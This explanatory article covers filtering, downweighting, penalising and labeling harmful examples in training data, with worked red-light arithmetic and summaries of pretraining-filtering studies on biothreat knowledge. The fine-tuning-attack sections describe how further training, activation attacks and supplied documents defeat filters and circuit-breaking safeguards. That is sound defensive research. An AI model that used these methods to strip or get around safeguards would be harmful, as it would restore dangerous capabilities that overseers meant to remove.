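# Filtering, Reweighting or Labeling Harmful Examples in Human Training Data

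## Mixed human data and the ways to treat its harmful part

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns a behavior from recordings of someone else performing it. A driving system can learn from the logs of human drivers, and a language model learns to write from text that people have written. Each recorded example is called a demonstration. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) observes that the approach is popular because it is often easy to show a behavior but hard to write a formula that rewards it.

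Human training data contains bad behavior as well as good. *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do* (Hoang, Mai and colleagues, 2025) mentions unsafe lane changes in driving data and wrong diagnoses in medical data as demonstrations that a system should avoid copying. Text from the web contains insults, fraud and sometimes information useful for making weapons. A developer can remove such examples before training (filtering) or keep them but reduce their influence (downweighting). The developer can also use them as negative examples, which train the model to make the behavior they show less likely. In conditional training, the developer keeps the bad examples but gives them a different marker from the good ones, so that the model can later be prompted with the marker for good examples.

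For language models, the choice comes up in both pretraining and fine-tuning. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which the model learns to predict an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning is a shorter stage that follows, using a smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose, such as model answers to users' questions.

### Imitation as maximum likelihood

A policy assigns a probability π(*a* | *s*) to every possible action *a* in each situation *s*. Behavior cloning, the most common way to learn from fixed recordings, chooses the policy that makes the recorded actions as probable as possible. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood estimation.

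The probability of one whole recording is a long product: the chance of the opening situation, times the policy's chance of the first action, times the chance that the world then moves to the second situation, and so on to the end. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The terms that describe the world do not depend on the policy, so they make no difference to which policy wins, and Xu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime*, set them aside as a constant. What remains to maximize is

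$$\sum_i \log \pi(a_i \mid s_i),$$

with one term for each recorded action. Training software usually minimizes the negative of this sum, so each action carries a loss of −log π(*a* | *s*). The loss is about 0.1 if the policy gave the recorded action a 90% chance, and 2.3 if it gave it 10%. As *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains, adjusting the policy to raise the likelihood makes it behave more like the person in the recordings.

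A language model fits the same description. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the next situation is the text with that token added. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) explains this correspondence, which makes next-token prediction a special case of behavior cloning.

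No term in the sum depends on whether the action was good. The literature speaks of an "expert", but Foster and colleagues stress that the expert can be any policy, good or bad. The consequence is easiest to see when the policy is a lookup table with an independent entry for each situation. In the solution Xu and colleagues give for this case, each entry copies the proportions of actions observed in the data. If people took an action in 10% of the recordings of a situation, the table assigns it a probability of 10%. For a situation that never occurs in the recordings, the solution spreads the probability evenly across actions.

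A looser version of the same rule holds for larger models. Rohatgi and colleagues restate a guarantee that applies when the family of candidate models includes the true source of the data. With *n* recordings and |Π| candidates, the squared Hellinger distance between model and source (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) is at most 2 log(|Π|/δ)/*n*, with probability at least 1 − δ. They add that if each sequence is given a score between 0 and 1, the model's average score falls short of the source's by no more than the Hellinger distance. They use the score to represent quality, but it can also be 1 for a harmful sequence and 0 for a harmless one. The inequality then implies that the model's rate of harm can't be far below the human rate when the distance is small. Reversing the scores shows that it can't be far above the human rate either. More data of the same mixture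 therefore brings the model's rate of harm closer to the human rate rather than to zero.

Real networks satisfy the assumption only roughly, and Rohatgi and colleagues prove that when it fails, errors can grow with the length of the sequence. The general tendency still appears in practice. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) found that a base model, meaning one that has only been pretrained, kept getting more toxic as the experimenters added more toxic text to its training data.

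### The treatments as changes to one sum

All of the treatments alter the same sum. Let *B* be the set of examples that a developer has marked as harmful. Give every example a weight *w*, allow an optional label *c* in front of it, and add a penalty of strength α:

$$\sum_i w_i \log \pi(a_i \mid s_i, c_i) \;+\; \alpha \sum_{i \in B} \log\bigl(1 - \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\bigr).$$

Plain imitation gives every example a weight of one and uses no labels or penalty. Filtering gives the examples marked as harmful a weight of zero, and downweighting gives them a weight between zero and one. A penalty gives them a weight of zero in the first part of the sum and includes them in the second part, so that the sum improves as the model assigns their actions less probability. Conditional training keeps every weight at one and puts a good or bad label in front of each example.

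The penalty term is the unlikelihood loss. *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov et al., 2019) introduced it to stop language models from repeating themselves, so the marked tokens were words that had already appeared in the text. Later papers, including *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi et al., 2023), applied it to harmful passages.

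Weights can also vary continuously with the quality of the example. In reward-weighted regression, each example has a score *R* for how desirable it is and receives the weight exp(*R*/β). If good examples score 0 and bad ones −1, then setting β to about 0.62 gives the bad ones a weight of 0.2. A smaller β brings the method closer to filtering, and a very large one brings it back to plain imitation. In *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback*, Hu, Tao and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a language model with this method, and also with filtering and with labeling, using a numerical score in the prompt as the label. The robotics textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) presents the same family of methods as variations on behavior cloning: keeping only the best recordings, weighting actions by quality, and conditioning on the outcome.

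A positive weight, however small, still trains the model toward the behavior marked as harmful. Hoang and colleagues criticize earlier work on mixed-quality recordings on these grounds. Most of that work imitates both good and poor demonstrations and only weights them differently.

In text, every token is both a target to predict and part of the context for later tokens. Loss masking gives a harmful passage zero weight as a target but keeps it as context. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) compares this with removal, which replaces each unwanted token with a blank placeholder. Masking keeps the surrounding text coherent, but the model may still form some internal representation of the masked material. A form of masking is already routine in fine-tuning on conversations. Hu and colleagues, for instance, computed the loss only on the answers, so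 the users' questions served as context but the model did not learn to write them.

### A worked example: one thousand drivers at a red light

Suppose a dataset records 1,000 drivers arriving at a red light, of whom 900 stop and 100 run it. Nobody has time to check every recording by hand, so the developer uses a classifier, a program that scores how harmful each recording looks. Recordings that score above the classifier threshold are flagged as harmful. The classifier flags 90 of the 100 drivers who ran the light and misses the other 10, which are called missed cases. It also wrongly flags 45 of the 900 who stopped, which are called false positives. In total, it flags 135 recordings. The 865 unflagged recordings consist of 855 stops and 10 violations.

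If the policy is a lookup table, each treatment reduces to a fraction.

| Treatment of the flagged recordings | Calculation | Learned chance of running the light |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 100 / 1,000 | 10% |
| Filtering | 10 / (10 + 855) = 10 / 865 | 1.2% |
| Downweighting to 0.2 | (10 + 0.2 × 90) / (865 + 0.2 × 135) = 28 / 892 | 3.1% |
| Conditional training, good label | 10 / 865 | 1.2% |
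| Conditional training, bad label | 90 / 135 | 67% |
| Unlikelihood penalty, α = 1 | (10 + 45) / 1,000 | 5.5% |

In the last line, the penalty lowers the chance of each flagged action. At a light with two possible actions, this raises the chance of the other, since log(1 − π(run)) equals log π(stop). The penalty therefore counts each of the 90 correctly flagged violations as a stop and each of the 45 wrongly flagged stops as a violation. With the 10 missed violations, 55 out of 1,000 examples count as violations.

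These figures describe a system that samples its actions from the learned probabilities. A system that always took the most likely action would stop every time, even after plain imitation. But always taking the most likely action works only where the harmful response is in the minority, which it sometimes isn't. For example, the usual human reply to an insult may well be another insult.

In a lookup table, using the good label gives exactly the same answer as filtering, because the two labels have separate entries and recordings labeled bad cannot affect what happens under the good label. Any advantage of conditional training over filtering must therefore come from parameters that are shared across situations, as they are in a neural network. A network could learn what a traffic light looks like, or how English grammar works, from recordings labeled bad and use that knowledge under the good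 label. However, the shared parameters could also carry over some of the bad behavior.

Some evidence suggests that sharing can help, though it concerns skill rather than harm. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares filtered cloning with a conditioned method on recordings of simulated walking robots. On the medium-quality recordings, the two were nearly level, with filtering at 58.1 and conditioning at 59.6. On the most mixed and lowest-quality recordings, conditioning scored 67.0, 12% higher than filtering's 59.7. But the conditioned method also gave extra weight to successful recordings and discouraged the policy from straying outside the data. Simpler conditioning without these additions scored 47.1 on the same recordings, so the label alone did not produce the gain.

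Labeling also doesn't remove any harm from the model as a whole. Averaged over all 1,000 recordings, the two labeled entries still give the original 10%. Conditional training ties the violations to one label, so its safety depends on never prompting the model with that label.

Wrong flags hurt the penalty far more than they hurt the other treatments. Suppose the classifier had caught the same 90 violations without flagging any lawful stops. Filtering would then give 10/910, or 1.1%, downweighting 3.0%, and the penalty 1.0%, the best of the three. The 45 wrong flags barely change the first two figures but multiply the penalty's by more than five. When a lawful stop is wrongly flagged, a filter loses one good example out of 900, while a penalty treats that stop as evidence for running the light. With these numbers, a full-strength penalty beats filtering only if the classifier wrongly flags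 at most one of the 900 drivers who stopped.

The penalty does worse when the harmful behavior is rare. If only 100 of 10,000 drivers run the light, a classifier with the same error rates flags 90 violations and 495 lawful stops. Filtering lowers the learned chance of running the light from 1% to about 0.1%. The penalty raises it to 505/10,000, or about 5%, which is five times the rate with no treatment.

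A choice between two actions is a severe test, but a language model chooses among many thousands of tokens. Wrongly flagging a harmless token shifts probability to many alternatives, few of them harmful. The penalty still has side effects. Welleck and colleagues calculate that at strength one, the update raises every other token whenever the marked token has a probability above one half. *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (2022) also criticizes the loss for boosting irrelevant tokens. The model moves away from the marked token without learning what to write instead.

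Lowering the threshold catches more harmful examples but also flags more harmless ones, so a developer can adjust the balance of errors by moving it. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), at the AI company Anthropic, removed documents that scored above a threshold from a pretraining set. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, they describe the threshold's position as a trade between safety and usefulness. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text related to biological threats and deliberately removed too much to miss less. Judging by the red-light figures, flagging too much is sensible for a filter but dangerous for a penalty. If a lower threshold caught 99 of the 100 violations but flagged 300 of the 900 stops, filtering would give 1/601, or 0.2%, and the penalty would give 301/1,000, or 30%.

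### Harmful conduct and hazardous knowledge

Harmful conduct is behavior a model should avoid regardless of what it knows, such as running a red light, insulting someone or complying with a dangerous request. Hazardous knowledge is information that could help someone cause serious harm, such as how to make a virus spread more easily, and it remains hazardous even in a model that behaves well. A model may have such knowledge but refuse every question about it, or it may agree to help and get the biology wrong.

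The red-light calculation suits conduct, where the aim is to make an act rare. Filtering makes the policy run the light less often but leaves it able to do so. With knowledge, the concern is whether anyone can get the information out of the model at all, so a low average rate is little comfort. Harmful examples that the filter misses therefore matter more, since a capable model might learn from just a few of them, a difficulty that Rathi and Radford note in earlier work. Labels also offer less protection. Chen and colleagues point out that conditional training still teaches the model the harmful material, and that a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards, might bring it out.

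O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that this distinction also explains why filtering seems to work better for removing knowledge than for removing propensities, their word for tendencies such as toxicity or a readiness to comply. The kind of knowledge they removed is precise and comes from a small subset of documents, so deleting those documents can leave a real gap in what the model knows. Propensities require no precise knowledge. The hypothesis is plausible, since a model can build an insult, though not a laboratory protocol, from ordinary words it saw in harmless sentences. Rathi and Radford, who removed medical text as a harmless stand-in for dangerous material, similarly argue that a model trained on data filtered for toxicity has still seen the words that toxic text uses, only in other contexts.

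Even after the documents are deleted, a model can get the knowledge from its prompt. The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained could answer questions about the removed subject when the prompt included a passage containing the answer.

The two kinds of harm also need different measurements. Researchers usually test hazardous knowledge with exam questions, where a score near chance suggests that the model lacks the knowledge. For conduct under pressure, they often report the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests with which a model complies in a test. These rates are often not easy to compare across studies. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons compare unlike quantities or rely on poor measurements. The number of attempts alone can change the reported rate. A model that complies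 on 5% of single attempts will comply at least once in ten independent attempts about 40% of the time.

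## The case for discarding harmful examples

After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a language model to refuse dangerous requests. People who favor filtering argue that this changes how the model behaves but leaves what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien and colleagues, opens with a passage from a 2023 paper by Jain and colleagues, who describe fine-tuning as a thin "wrapper" over capabilities that remain and that a little more training can revive. Developers can also try to remove knowledge after pretraining, which is called unlearning, but Chen and colleagues note that it may be unable to fully remove harmful content without damaging other abilities.

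If that is right, the sure way to keep something out of a model is never to teach it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that users cannot reactivate a capability the model never learned. O'Brien and colleagues add that such a model doesn't have to be well behaved. A model that doesn't know how to make a bomb is unlikely to be much help to a bomber, even if it never refuses a request.

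The argument matters most for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A company that keeps its weights private can screen requests and answers, and it can withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous. Once it has published the weights it can do neither, and users can retrain their copies however they like. According to O'Brien and colleagues, a few hundred steps of further training, or fewer, have consistently undone earlier safeguards, including ones built to resist tampering. (A step is one adjustment of the weights, made after the model has processed a small batch of examples.)

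An attacker can't reactivate knowledge that a model never learned, but can still teach it to the model. The value of filtering therefore depends on how much harder it is to supply missing knowledge than to uncover knowledge the model already has. The case for filtering is also weaker for conduct than for knowledge, since some evidence suggests that training only on safe text can weaken a model's refusals.

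### A filtering pipeline, step by step

A filter needs a definition of what to remove. O'Brien and colleagues based theirs on the public Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) dataset, which includes 24,453 scientific papers on subjects close to biological threats and 66,360 on general biology. The threat-related papers stand in for dangerous material but are harmless enough to study openly. WMDP's datasets and exam questions cost more than $200,000 to produce.

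The pipeline starts with a keyword screen. A large language model picked out technical terms from the threat-related papers that rarely appear in ordinary text, then checked each term a second time. The researchers kept a term only if threat-related papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences in the labeled biology papers, which left 6,178 terms. A document with two or more of these terms goes on to the next stage, and every other document stays in the training data without further review. Looking up words takes so little computation that ordinary processors can do it for some 410 million documents.

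The screen cleared about 92% of the pretraining documents. On labeled test documents, it caught 98% of the threat-related ones, but only about half of the documents it flagged were threat-related. That share is probably much lower on the open web, where such material is rarer.

A trained classifier then scores the flagged documents. O'Brien and colleagues used ModernBERT-Large, a small language model that sorts text instead of writing it, and trained it on about 198,000 examples. A classifier trained only on scientific papers might miss the same information in a lecture or an exam, so they had a language model rewrite papers in those forms. They also added about 75,000 web documents that a larger model had labeled. The classifier processes long documents in chunks and estimates the probability that each chunk contains threat-related material.

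O'Brien and colleagues set the threshold at 0.0105, so a single chunk with an estimated probability of just over 1% was enough to remove the whole document. (Rathi and Radford's token-level filter can remove a few words and leave the rest.) In the final phase of training, which uses a richer mix of scientific and instructional text, this threshold removed about 5% of the documents, compared with the 2% that a threshold of 0.5 would have removed.

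These stages added less than 1% to the computation needed to train one model:

| Stage | Share of one model's training computation |
|---|---|
| Keyword screen | negligible |
| Labeling web documents with a large model | 0.14% |
| Generating synthetic examples | 0.42% |
| Training the classifier | 0.02% |
| Running the classifier on flagged documents | 0.25% |
| Total | 0.83% |

More than half of the total went into preparing examples for the classifier. Filtering looks more demanding when measured in machine time. The run occupied 80 H100 chips for about a day and a half, or some 2,900 chip-hours, which is nearly a fifth of the about 15,600 needed to train one model. However, a developer can reuse the filtered data for any number of models.

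The last stage, retraining from scratch, is the most expensive. Each model took about five days on 128 chips, and a computing contract worth $476,000 covered the pretraining runs for the whole project. That is modest for research, but a company with a finished frontier model would have to pay to pretrain it again.

Filtering also produces one model with one fixed set of abilities. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls it "a blunt instrument" for this reason. A developer that wanted one version for a vetted virology laboratory and another for the public would have to train both. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) proposes a method called GRAM to avoid this. GRAM adds a separate group of neurons for each sensitive subject and lets only that group learn from text on the subject. Deleting the group afterwards removes most of what the model learned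 from that text. With four subjects, a single training run gives 16 possible versions of the model.

In Anthropic's tests on models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters, GRAM matched filtering and resisted attempts to recover the deleted knowledge about as well. The tests measured text prediction rather than performance on practical tasks, and Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its products.

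### What the filtered models knew

To measure the effect of filtering, O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in their data. Each model processed 550 billion tokens, 500 billion in the main phase of pretraining and 50 billion in the final phase. The study first appeared in August 2025 and later at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference.

They concentrated on two filters. The strong filter skipped the classifier and removed every document that the keyword screen had flagged, which came to 8.4% of the documents in the main phase and 9.4% in the final phase. The weak filter did the same in the main phase but used the classifier in the final phase, where it removed 5.0%. The researchers replaced the removed documents with others that the keyword screen had flagged but the classifier had cleared, which kept the amount of science in the data about the same.

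O'Brien and colleagues tested hazardous knowledge with WMDP's biology exam, which has four options per question, so random guessing scores 25%. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original exam, so they dropped 405 questions that three other language models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version that hides the options. For each question, they measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately and counted the most probable one as its choice.

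| Model | Hazardous knowledge, options shown | Hazardous knowledge, options hidden | General knowledge (MMLU) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 42.97% | 36.34% | 44.92% | 56.05% |
| Strong filter | 35.37% | 24.44% | 43.21% | 55.53% |
| Weak filter | 33.99% | 26.77% | 44.82% | 57.88% |

Both filtered models score about as well as guessing when the answer options are hidden, but better than guessing when the options are shown. In that second condition, the weakly filtered model scores 9 points above chance, half the unfiltered model's margin of 18 points. Some of this may be skill at multiple-choice tests, which no filter would remove. Even so, the results don't support the claim that the filter reduced the models to guessing in general.

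Filtering could also have lowered the scores by removing practice with exam questions rather than information about biology. O'Brien and colleagues checked this by training the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered model on nearly 99,000 more multiple-choice documents. Both gained about two points on the hazardous questions, but the gap stayed at about ten points, so it seems to reflect a difference in knowledge.

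Filtering did little harm to unrelated abilities. The strong filter lowered scores on MMLU, a broad exam covering subjects from law to physics, by 1.7 points, and the weak filter lowered them by 0.1. The higher average under the weak filter comes almost entirely from LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, where the score rose from 47% to 54%. LAMBADA scores also rose by eight to ten points after the extra multiple-choice training, so the increase is weak evidence that filtering improves a model. Scores on the two remaining tests, both of everyday reasoning, barely changed.

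O'Brien and colleagues were surprised that removing nearly a tenth of a model's training documents had so little effect. They concluded that removing too little is a more common danger than removing too much. This holds for the general tests they used, but those tests could miss damage in specialist fields related to the removed one.

Besides removing documents, O'Brien and colleagues added false ones about the same subjects to the final phase of training, expecting a misinformed model to be safer than an ignorant one. The false documents slowed relearning slightly on one test, but they often raised the model's scores on the hazardous questions. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that biology-sounding text helped the models exploit patterns in the questions, and that the false documents were too disconnected to give the models coherent false beliefs.

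### Fine-tuning attacks

A stronger test of the argument is whether an attacker can put the knowledge back. O'Brien and colleagues trained their finished models on the threat-related papers, including those the exam questions were based on. The training went through the collection twice, for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The largest comparable attack they found in earlier work ran for 3,000 steps.

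For comparison, the researchers also attacked models protected by circuit breaking, one of the strongest safeguards available for a finished model. Circuit breaking trains a small set of added weights to scramble the model's internal activity whenever it processes harmful material. Before any tampering, the two approaches performed about equally well. Circuit breaking did better on exam questions that included answer options, and filtering did better on questions without them.

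A small amount of adversarial training on the papers returned the circuit-broken models to the level of the unprotected one. The filtered models also learned from the papers, but after all 10,000 steps they still scored well below an unfiltered model that had not been attacked.

Benign fine-tuning gives the clearest evidence that safety training hides knowledge without erasing it. The researchers trained the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, with no threat-related papers. Circuit breaking again failed quickly, while the filtered models' scores didn't change. The Wikipedia text contained almost nothing about the subject, so the knowledge that reappeared must already have been in the weights.

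Other defenses outperformed filtering against some attacks. Attacks that altered the models' internal activity without retraining them were surprisingly effective against the filtered models when the exam listed the answer options. Circuit breaking combined with a form of adversarial training did better than filtering in that case. Circuit breaking was also more effective than filtering when the attacker put 16 solved questions in the prompt.

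A filter that withstands 10,000 steps of training should stop people with little data or expertise, but it would only delay a well-funded group. O'Brien and colleagues call this resistance rather than robustness because they don't expect a filter to withstand unlimited training on high-quality data. Each attack took about 17 hours on two chips, a tiny fraction of the compute used for pretraining, and anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run several thousand more. They argue that the main obstacle is finding good material to train on, and they point to the $200,000 spent on WMDP. That sum also paid for exam questions, which an attacker wouldn't need, and they estimate that an attacker's data would cost tens of thousands of dollars.

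### Anthropic's 2025 experiment

In August 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested filtering of pretraining data about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They compared six kinds of classifier, from a simple list of names to Claude 3.5 Sonnet prompted with a written policy. They rated most of them by F1, which combines the share of harmful documents caught with the share of flags that are correct and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. Sonnet scored 0.96, and a much smaller model that they had trained for the task scored 0.94. They used the smaller model because running Sonnet on the whole pretraining set would have cost too much.

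These scores were a poor guide to how well the filters worked. When Chen and colleagues added Sonnet as a second step after the small classifier, the model trained on the resulting data did slightly better on the hazardous questions than a model trained on the unfiltered data. They suggest that the scores were misleading because language models had written the test documents, which may differ from real pretraining documents. A developer who judges a filter only by its score on labeled examples could therefore end up with one that doesn't work.

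With the small classifier alone, accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, each with an error of 0.4 points. Chen and colleagues report this as a 33% reduction, which can look puzzling next to a drop of 2.9 points. The explanation is that a model with no knowledge at all would still get 25% by guessing, so they count only the margin above that:

$$\frac{30.8 - 25}{33.7 - 25} = \frac{5.8}{8.7} \approx 0.67$$

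On a thousand questions, the unfiltered model would get 337 right and the filtered one 308, compared with 250 for guessing. Filtering therefore removes 33% of the original model's margin over guessing.

Subtracting chance is the right way to measure lost knowledge, but small errors can change the result a lot when accuracy is only slightly above chance. If the two accuracies were at opposite ends of their error ranges, the reduction could be anywhere from 25% to 41%. By the same formula, the weak filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed 50% of the margin above chance with answer options shown and 84% with them hidden. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different models and different selections of questions. Both filters clearly reduced hazardous knowledge, but neither removed all of it, as measured by ordinary multiple-choice questions.

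Chen and colleagues found no significant loss in general knowledge, harmless chemistry and biology, mathematics, code or prose at the threshold they chose. They drew the filtered set from a larger pool so that both models trained on the same number of examples. They left fine-tuning attacks to future work, so their result supports the claim that filtering reduces harmful knowledge but doesn't show whether the reduction lasts.

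### Information supplied in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues measured how far a filtered model can make up for missing knowledge with facts from its prompt, using 1,000 new questions based on the summaries of biology papers. The filtered models scored close to chance in the closed-book version, which showed only the question, but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model in the open-book version, which also included the summary.

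This is why O'Brien and colleagues combine filtering with circuit breaking. A circuit-broken model does badly on the open-book questions because the safeguard disrupts its handling of the subject, wherever the information comes from. Filtering holds up better than circuit breaking under fine-tuning. Together they gave the best overall protection, but an attacker who first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the passage defeated every combination tested.

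The seriousness of this limit depends on what a model can do with a document. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues played it down in a footnote, arguing that anyone who could give a model a search tool could also search for themselves, so the model would add little. On the forum LessWrong, lead author O'Brien (2026) later called that reasoning a product of the chatbot era. He knows how to code, yet AI agents that run his experiments around the clock help him enormously. He now considers filtering alone insufficient for open-weight models and worries that the paper painted "a too rosy picture" of it. The experimental results still stand, but filtering protects against less than it seemed to in 2025.

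A more capable model might also work out the missing knowledge. A commenter on O'Brien's summary of the paper objected that a model with a good grasp of physics and chemistry could reconstruct much of what a filter had removed, especially if the user described the goal without naming it. The commenter conceded that language models had so far been bad at this kind of invention, but that is less reassuring now that models have improved. Exam questions about facts do not test for this ability.

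The same weakness can be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such a company could train one filtered model and give only trusted users access to a database of the removed material. The model would then use the database to give a vetted biologist informed answers, but would have little information on the subject when answering anyone else.

### What developers disclose

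Several large developers, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, said in 2025 that they filtered pretraining data for harmful content. OpenAI's documentation for its open-weight model gpt-oss, quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), mentions filtering "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". But O'Brien and colleagues found that no developer said precisely what it had removed, how much, by what method or with what effect. Stella Biderman, a co-author, told Fortune that the companies withheld these details for competitive reasons and out of concern about copyright.

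In 2026, developers still disclosed little about how they filtered training data. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that their published descriptions often omit how much data they filtered and how much computation they used to do it, which makes their results hard to compare. In November, the American company Reflection released its first open-weight model with a longer account of its filtering than most developers give. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, sexual and similar content, and personal information from the pretraining data. The company's plans for future filtering include detection tailored to individual harms.

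Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, reported in October that the Chinese company Moonshot had deliberately reduced the hacking ability of its newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from its training text and from the tasks it used for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Moonshot reported that the model scored 81% on the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version without these measures.

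That is a cut of about a tenth, and the model still outperformed its predecessor. O'Brien called the results weak. Hacking may be harder to filter out than biology, because a model that writes good software already has much of the skill needed to attack it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists as unsolved the question of how well filtering can limit a dangerous ability that is closely tied to a useful one.

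## The case for weighting harmful examples down

A filter gives each example a weight of one or zero, but bad behavior usually comes in degrees. A driver who brakes late at a red light is worse than a careful driver and much better than one who runs the light. With a filter, the developer has to treat the late braker like one of the other two, whereas downweighting lets the developer give that example a weight between zero and one.

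The argument is strongest where good data is scarce. *How to Leverage Diverse Demonstrations in Offline Imitation Learning* (Yue, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving company with a few recordings from experienced drivers and many from ordinary ones. A policy cloned from the small set alone is fragile, because a small mistake can lead it to a situation that no expert recorded, where it has nothing to imitate and makes further mistakes. *Theoretical Analysis of Offline Imitation With Supplementary Dataset* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gives a bound for lookup tables in which the shortfall from expert performance is proportional to |*S*|*H*²/*N*, where |*S*| is the number of possible situations, *H* the length of the task and *N* the number of expert recordings. By this bound, a task twice as long needs four times as many expert recordings.

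Ordinary recordings can fill the gaps, but copying them at full weight can lower the model's score. Li and colleagues prove that in the worst case, a model that clones the whole pool scores about (1 − η)(*V*<sub>expert</sub> − *V*<sub>other</sub>) below the experts, where η is the share of expert recordings and *V* is each group's average score. If experts make up 10% of the pool and score 100 while everyone else scores 40, the shortfall is about 54 points, and more data of the same kind doesn't reduce it.

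The damage a bad example does depends on the situation in which it occurs. In the analysis by Li and colleagues, a wrong action does harm in situations that experts also reach, but little harm in situations they never reach, because a policy that imitates experts well won't reach those either. This is less reassuring for a language model, because its users choose the situation. With a single message, a user can start an ugly exchange that a good writer might never enter.

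Uncertain labels are not always a good reason to weight examples down rather than discard them. Suppose a well-calibrated classifier rates each of 100 similar recordings as 60% likely to be harmful. A filter with a threshold of 50% discards them all, including about 40 good ones. A weight of 0.4 keeps them all but reduces the influence of good and bad recordings equally, so the policy learns from the equivalent of about 16 good recordings and 24 bad ones. This may be better than discarding them if good recordings are rare and the bad ones are merely clumsy. It is worse if the bad ones are dangerous and the developer has plenty of other data, as developers usually do with web text.

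### Weights from a classifier

Weighting requires a number for every example. *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration* (2019) used confidence scores to reweight demonstrations of mixed quality, such as crowdsourced ones. Having experts assign these scores is slow, so later methods train a classifier to compare a few trusted demonstrations with the whole unlabeled pool. The classifier gives each example a score *c* between 0 and 1, which is higher for examples that resemble the trusted ones. The example's weight is *c*/(1 − *c*).

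The formula comes from importance weighting, a standard statistical method for learning about one population from a sample of another. Let *p*<sub>T</sub> be the frequency of a given action in a given situation among the trusted demonstrations, and *p*<sub>U</sub> its frequency in the pool. The developer can train as if every example came from the trusted demonstrators by weighting each pool example by *p*<sub>T</sub>/*p*<sub>U</sub>, because *p*<sub>U</sub> × *p*<sub>T</sub>/*p*<sub>U</sub> = *p*<sub>T</sub>.

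Estimating the two frequencies separately and dividing them is impractical for complicated data, as Li and colleagues point out, but a classifier can learn the ratio directly. For each situation and action, its training objective is to choose the *c* that maximizes

$$p_T \log c + p_U \log(1 - c).$$

The slope of this expression is *p*<sub>T</sub>/*c* − *p*<sub>U</sub>/(1 − *c*). Setting the slope to zero gives *c* = *p*<sub>T</sub>/(*p*<sub>T</sub> + *p*<sub>U</sub>), so *c*/(1 − *c*) = *p*<sub>T</sub>/*p*<sub>U</sub>. An output of 0.2 gives a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, which means the action is a quarter as common among the trusted demonstrators as in the pool. An output of 0.8 gives a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4, which means the action is four times as common among them. The weight is very sensitive to the classifier's output when that output is near one. For example, moving from 0.98 to 0.99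 raises the weight from 49 to 99.

If the trusted drivers in the red-light example never run the light, the true ratio for running it is zero, so perfect density-ratio weights would remove all 100 violations among the 1,000 drivers, just as a perfect filter would. If the classifier instead gives violations an output of 0.2, each violation keeps a weight of 0.25, while each stop has a weight of 1/0.9, or 1.11. The learned chance of running the light is then 25/(1,000 + 25), or 2.4%, because of the classifier's errors.

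Weighting helps only if the classifier generalizes from the trusted demonstrations to similar examples. Li and colleagues prove that if the classifier is a lookup table that only memorizes the trusted demonstrations, weighting gives exactly the same policy as cloning the trusted set alone, because any good example that appears only in the pool gets *c* = 0 and drops out. In tests on four simulated robots with one expert recording each, they found that a penalty on abrupt changes in the classifier's output was crucial to performance.

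However, generalizing from a few examples is hard. *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* (2026) warns that the classifier's boundary becomes biased when the pool is far larger than the trusted set, which makes the weights unreliable. The pool usually is far larger, since the shortage of trusted data is the main reason to use it.

### Weights from scores

Reward-weighted regression weights each example by exp(*R*/β), so it needs a score *R* for each example instead of a trusted set. The table shows the effect of β at the red light, assuming every stop is correctly scored 0 and every violation −1.

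| β | Weight of a violation | Learned chance of running the light |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00005 | 0.0005% |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 1.5% |
| 1 | 0.37 | 3.9% |
| 5 | 0.82 | 8.3% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 9.9% |

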